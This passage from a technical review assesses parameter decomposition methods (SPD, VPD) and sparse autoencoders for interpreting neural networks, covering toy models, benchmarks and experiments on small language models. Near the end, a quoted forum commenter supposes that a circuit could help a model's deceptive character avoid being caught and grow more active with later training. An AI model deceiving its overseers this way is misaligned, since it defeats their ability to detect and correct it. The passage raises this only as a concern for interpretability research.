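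Chrisman and colleagues included this network mainly because L3D, like APD, relies on gradients and so on the effects of small changes. To check how far those effects extend, they moved the weights a long way along one direction. The output matching that direction changed a lot and the others only slightly, although the changes to the others grew with distance. In the first network, they could switch off a single feature this way. Gradients therefore worked well enough on these networks, but Chrisman and colleagues expect gradients to fail on some circuits in other networks.

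They also ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that every output depends on. L3D may miss such a circuit because it searches for sparsely used directions. The identity matrix in TMS 5-2 is one example, and according to SPD, the output matrix of the residual MLP is another.

### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Some tend to occur together, and others are nested, as when a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied how this affects sparse autoencoders in *Feature Hedging*, using a minimal example. It had two features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each with the value 1 when active. The autoencoder had a single unit, so it could represent only one of the two features.

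When feature 1 occurred 25% of the time and feature 2 occurred independently 20% of the time, the unit learned feature 1 alone. When feature 2 instead occurred on 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and never without it, the unit mixed in feature 2 at about a quarter of the strength of feature 1.

The unit mixes in some of feature 2 because this lowers the squared error. On an input with feature 1, a unit that represents feature 1 alone leaves an average error of 0.2, all of it from feature 2. The direction with the smallest error mixes the features in the ratio 1 to 0.24 and leaves 0.15. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. When feature 2 was merely more common with feature 1 than without it, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented hedging. When feature 2 was less common with feature 1, the unit mixed in a negative amount of feature 2, and the penalty didn't help. An autoencoder with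 two units learned both features correctly in these two cases.

With nested features, a second unit causes a different fault, called absorption. Because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active unit than with two, the first unit turns off whenever feature 2 is present, and the second unit represents both features.

Parameter decomposition might have the same problem. Take a matrix with columns W_1 and W_2, and suppose feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, both at value 1. The expected parts are W_1 e_1ᵀ and W_2 e_2ᵀ, where e_1 and e_2 read features 1 and 2. But the matrix is also the sum of these two parts:

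- A = W_1 (e_1 − e_2)ᵀ
- B = (W_1 + W_2) e_2ᵀ

When only feature 1 is active, the network needs only A. When both features are active, A computes 1 − 1 = 0 and the network needs only B, whereas the expected split needs both its parts. Removing A or B where it isn't needed doesn't change the output, so masking can't distinguish this split from the expected one. SPD's importance penalty would favor A and B. VPD's penalty on frequent use would too, because A is active less often than the expected part for feature 1.

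A and B are arguably the correct answer for these data, since each handles one of the two situations that occur. But if the features' values vary independently, A is rarely exactly 0, and most of the advantage disappears. The standard toy models vary the values and make the features independent, so a method that absorbs nested features could pass all of them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger test for sparse autoencoders, *SynthSAEBench*. They generated activations from 16,384 features with known directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, and children of the same parent never occur together. A child's strength also rises with its parent's, and weak correlations link features across the whole set.

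They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 units each and treated every unit as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of a unit's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. A perfect score is 1. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information needed for a higher score was present.

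The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains successively larger groups of units to rebuild the input on their own, had the best feature scores but poor reconstructions. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick units one at a time and subtract each unit's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstructions but poor feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit reconstructions improved while the match to the true features got worse, because the autoencoders were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

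Some of the shortfall follows from the design, since hedging is expected with four times as many features as units. The authors chose this ratio because they believe autoencoders for language models are always too narrow, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. The test is therefore most informative when a method fails it, because the data satisfy the main assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that each feature is a direction.

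*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses the same data to check the scores that researchers rely on when they don't know the true features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and compared how three of these scores ranked them with how well they had recovered the features. One score, which measures how well deleting units removes a spurious association from a classifier, gave better autoencoders lower ranks when many units were deleted. Shi and colleagues describe a related problem in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

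Parameter decomposition can't use these data directly because they are only activations, with no network that computes anything from them. A tester could instead train a toy model of superposition on nested features, first with fixed values and then with values that vary independently. They could then check whether SPD returns A and B in the first case and one part per feature in the second.

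## What carried over to language models

When Goodfire released SPD in June 2025, it said the method's stability on toy models removed key barriers to scaling. Researchers have since applied SPD and its successors to several small language models. The methods still leave spare subcomponents unused, so that toy result clearly carried over. However, the decompositions reproduce language models much less accurately than they reproduce toy models, and separate runs agree less with each other.

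### SPD on two sentences

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs decomposed GPT-2-small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They used two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf, and SPD found 96 active subcomponents. They call this a 99% reduction in size, but note that an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and spreads its attention evenly. The 96 subcomponents therefore don't account for everything the network does.

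Three of the subcomponents, all in the first MLP layer, responded only to pieces of the athletes' names: "obe", "Bryant" and "Woods". When Christensen and Riggs suppressed the matching directions in the original weights, the probability of the correct sport fell sharply, with little effect on other sentences. For Bryant, the largest drop required suppressing a direction on both names. After the edits, the model could still recall an athlete from the sport, naming Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

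Such narrow data caused a problem that the standard toy tests hadn't shown. Two sentences need so little of the network that training can build a new circuit from unused subcomponents, such as a few in the last layer that write the answer directly. The decomposition would then be small and accurate, but it would describe a circuit the original network doesn't have. To prevent this, Christensen and Riggs added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced and the rest of the original network left in place, so an invented circuit may be missing some of the parts it needs.

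Removing parts recovered from narrow data can also disrupt a model on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-block model of similar size using only two lines of Python as data, and found that removing any recovered part badly disrupted the model on ordinary text. They measured this on more than 100,000 tokens, whereas Christensen and Riggs checked their edits on 100 short factual sentences. The GPT-2 result is therefore decent evidence that the link from athlete to sport runs through the first MLP layer, but weaker evidence that SPD isolated the network's own mechanisms.

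### VPD on a complete language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. Processing a token required an average of 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%.

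The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text under different masks, without the Δ-components that hold whatever the subcomponents leave out. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the target model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
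|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

The last column exaggerates small differences, because a model improves slowly late in training. Even so, the 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as needed predict text only about as well as the target model did after an eighth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally well.

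Masks chosen to do damage have a much larger effect. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target model is 0.83. It rises to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. These masks weaken only parts that VPD marks as unneeded, so some combinations of those parts clearly matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much better result is possible, though they don't want complete robustness.

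The VPD announcement describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models people care about. This seems optimistic, given how quickly the output breaks down as the search gets longer.

The prediction about spare subcomponents held up much better. SPD had split the identity matrix in TMS 5-2 into two parts even with room for 20. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on the language model by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponent slots. Each time, VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Even the smallest run had over 19,000 slots, so the experiment did not test what happens when there are too few.

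### The comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate one of the network's MLP layers while using only a few active units. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also write to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or total active parameters.

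This comparison gave VPD an advantage because VPD trains on the network's final output, while transcoders usually train to match individual layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. A transcoder can receive either the original network's activations or activations that earlier transcoders have altered. Transcoders trained on one kind of input raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5 when given the other. They had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing each layer. VPD's results barely changed between the two conditions, which suggests that its parts follow the original computation more closely, even though the best transcoders gave more accurate output.

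VPD's parts were also about as easy to interpret as the units of transcoders trained layer by layer. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD scored this well only when they ignored importances below 0.1, which contribute little to the output.

### What had to change, and whether toy tests had shown it

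| Change | Reason | Had a toy test shown the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for harmful masks | Decompositions of larger networks failed under badly chosen masks | No, random masks were enough on many toy models |
| Importance functions with wider input | The same word can matter in one place and not in another | Not the standard toys, but the toy induction head needed one |
| Penalty on frequent use | Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs | No, though a theoretical network with 64 circuits shows the problem |
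| Lowering the exponent p from 2 to 0.4 during training | A low p comes closer to counting parts but is harder to train | Partly, since SPD had trained more easily with p = 2 |
| No negative masks | They made training unstable | Yes, but researchers misread the symptom |
| Explicit clustering | Matching thousands of subcomponents by eye is impractical | Yes, deeper residual MLPs spread each mechanism over several matrices |

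The first change is the most important. The standard toy models didn't show the need for it because, in the residual MLP's input matrix and in the idealized pentagon with one active feature, no choice of masks can do any harm once SPD has found the right parts. But a language model has thousands of parts whose small effects can cancel or add up.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model that correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". The smallest set of subcomponents they found that still gave this prediction, with all the others removed, had 14 members. But the prediction failed completely when masks chosen to disrupt it could restore any mixture of the others. For the same bracket predicted right after "u", a search that allowed for such masks kept 162 subcomponents.

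The wider importance functions also added far more weights to the method than the toy tests suggested. On the one-layer residual MLP, SPD's importance functions have less than a tenth as many weights as the matrices they help to decompose. VPD's single importance network is an eight-layer transformer with a width of 2,048. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, 19 times the 28 million under study. Christensen and Riggs had used attention in their importance function for the toy induction head, but for GPT-2-small they returned to a simpler function that takes only the vector at the current position as input.

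A toy test did show the fault caused by negative masks. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues had shown that subcomponents split into spurious pieces when the importance penalty was too high. This looked like an ordinary effect of a badly chosen penalty, because they could tell from the toy model's known answer that the result was wrong, but not why. The splitting largely disappeared when they later removed negative masks, which they called a math bug.

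The clustering procedure groups subcomponents whose importances are high at the same token. It would miss the connection between the toy induction head's queries and keys, which work together but are active at different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They rarely used clustering in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense individually.

### Agreement between runs

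Without a known answer, researchers can check whether runs with different random seeds find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts from full VPD runs clearly had something in common but were far from identical. They used the mean max cosine similarity, which compares each part with its best match. It was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. For whole rank-one matrices, where both directions had to match, it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents.

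Two runs can both be correct and still have low agreement, because they can split a high-rank mechanism differently, as with the identity matrix in TMS 5-2. If one run splits that matrix along its two axes and another along the diagonals, each direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with its best match, and each rank-one matrix only 0.5. The scores fall further as rank rises. If two runs perfectly recovered a block of rank 50 but split it along unrelated sets of perpendicular directions, the cosines between best-matching directions would average only about 0.35.

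If high rank were the main cause, merging the parts of each mechanism should raise agreement between runs, because their sum doesn't depend on how a run splits the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues' clustered components reached only 0.32, compared with 0.28 for single parts, which suggests that high rank isn't the whole explanation. But they hadn't tuned the clustering carefully, so it may have grouped the wrong parts.

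Vigouroux and Sharkey describe another possible cause, which they call system drift. The query and key matrices of an attention layer can both rotate the directions they write to and still work together. Harmful masks should prevent this, since a decomposed key must also work with the original query, but Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found lower agreement for the writing directions of queries and keys. A run may also not have trained for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it possible that many equally faithful decompositions exist, in which case there would be no single correct one to find.

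High agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct either, because seeds can evidently agree on units whose number and meaning depend on the size of the dictionary. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored 0.81 between seeds, far above VPD. But when Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large transcoders of this type, 57% of the units in the small one had more than one match in the large one, a sign of feature splitting, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

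### Nested targets

A different check uses nested targets. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their method on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", both together and separately. The four-layer model completes these lines with "np" and "pd". Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, 32 seemed to serve both, and only eight had no strong match.

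On the same two lines, however, the full VPD decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 subcomponents, 22 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to merging, which narrow data can cause. The nested runs could agree because they all merge parts in the same way, so the check can't determine how many separate mechanisms the network has.

### Edits the decomposition was not trained for

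An edit tests whether parts do what their descriptions predict. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the four-layer model, follows the same reasoning. If the parts allow targeted, predictable edits, they probably capture something real in the network.

Removing a part is a weak test of this kind, because the methods already train parts to be removable on inputs that don't need them. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also tried to rewire a 12-block model so that "numpy" would lead to "pd" and "pandas" to "np". They swapped the writing directions of two subcomponents in an attention value matrix, and of another two in an MLP output matrix, and left the reading directions unchanged.

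The edited model produced the swapped completions, including in ordinary code. On most other text, its divergence from the original was below 0.1, even where the original predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The experiment tested the swap only on these two pairs, which were chosen in advance, so the result wasn't picked from many attempts. It is strong evidence that these parts detect the library's name and output its abbreviation. It doesn't show that the rest of the decomposition is equally accurate, and short memorized sequences are relatively easy to edit.

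Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar edit by hand. They found a subcomponent in the four-layer model that is important at the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its writing direction to favor the letter "o", so the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the same matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons than the hand edit but more on other text, and one trained on 947 examples did better on both. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had dedicated subcomponents. The adapters also depended on the decomposition, because they used the subcomponent to find the training examples. The decomposition's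 main practical use may be to find the right places in a text when nobody has labeled them.

On a larger scale, Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the parts that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute of the full VPD run. A model made only of these parts had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. The parts are therefore mostly sufficient for CSS, but the list may not be complete. Vigouroux and Sharkey also used a test for hidden duplicates, which they first tried on a toy network with two copies of one mechanism. It gave preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had missed some duplicates, so the problem studied in the toy network appears to occur in a language model too.

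### Planting a known mechanism

None of these checks compares a part with a known answer. The SPD paper suggests inserting an identity matrix into a language model, which would allow such a comparison. In the four-layer model, an identity matrix in the residual stream would have rank 768. If VPD needed 768 subcomponents to represent it at every token, the average number of active subcomponents would rise from 205 to 973, so testers would have to count the identity matrix's subcomponents separately.

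The embedding matrix has a known correct decomposition, so a test wouldn't need to plant one. Each position in a text contains exactly one token, and the network uses only that token's vector out of the 50,277 in the matrix. The correct decomposition should therefore have one part per token, just as the one for TMS 5-2 has one part per feature. The test would need at least 50,277 slots, more than VPD had for the other 24 matrices together. The expected decomposition is also certain only at the input, because the four-layer model uses the same matrix again at the end to score all possible next tokens, much as the toy model of superposition uses W twice, and it isn't clear which token vectors it needs there.

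As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published either test on a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding, and Vigouroux and Sharkey used a planted identity only in the toy model. Running these tests on a language model would be a natural next step, because it would show whether a method can still recover a known mechanism among thousands of unknown ones.

### Whether real computation is sparse enough

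All of these methods look for parts that many inputs don't need. A commenter on the forum page for VPD objected that the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many tokens. In the commenter's example, a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid being caught might matter on one token in 10,000 during the first stage of training, but much more often after later training if it drove serious deception. The commenter also doubted that transformers are very sparse in general, but would not have been surprised if small ones had complete sparse explanations.

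Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts that almost every token needs. Their example is a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues conceded that VPD would struggle if many circuits in one layer were active on every token. They expect that separating circuits would lower the training loss if the circuits are active on most tokens but not always together, though they don't know whether VPD would manage it in practice.

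A small calculation supports their reply in the simplest case. Suppose two circuits in one matrix are each needed on 90% of tokens, independently of each other. The correct split uses 1.8 parts per token on average, while a split that mixes the circuits uses 1.98, because it uses both parts whenever either circuit is active. The correct split's penalty is therefore only 9% lower, compared with almost half when each circuit is needed on 5% of tokens. If circuits outnumber dimensions, the mixed split can even have the lower penalty, as it would in TMS 5-2 if the features were active often enough. The reply therefore holds for a few common circuits in a layer, but not for a large number in superposition.

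The figure of 205 parts per token doesn't show whether the language model's computation is sparse, because VPD's training rewards using fewer parts. The model predicts less accurately when it runs on those parts alone, which could be because the method is imperfect or because the computation isn't sparse.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) provides mixed evidence from a different kind of decomposition. It rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Deleting the least effective 70% of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01, but the connections that helped prediction still outnumbered the original parameters. The researchers suspect a better choice of features would give a sparser description.

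The commenter's concern about later training is also untested. The four-layer model, the 12-block model and GPT-2-small all learned only to predict text, so these decompositions can't show whether circuits become less sparse when developers further train a model as an assistant or agent.
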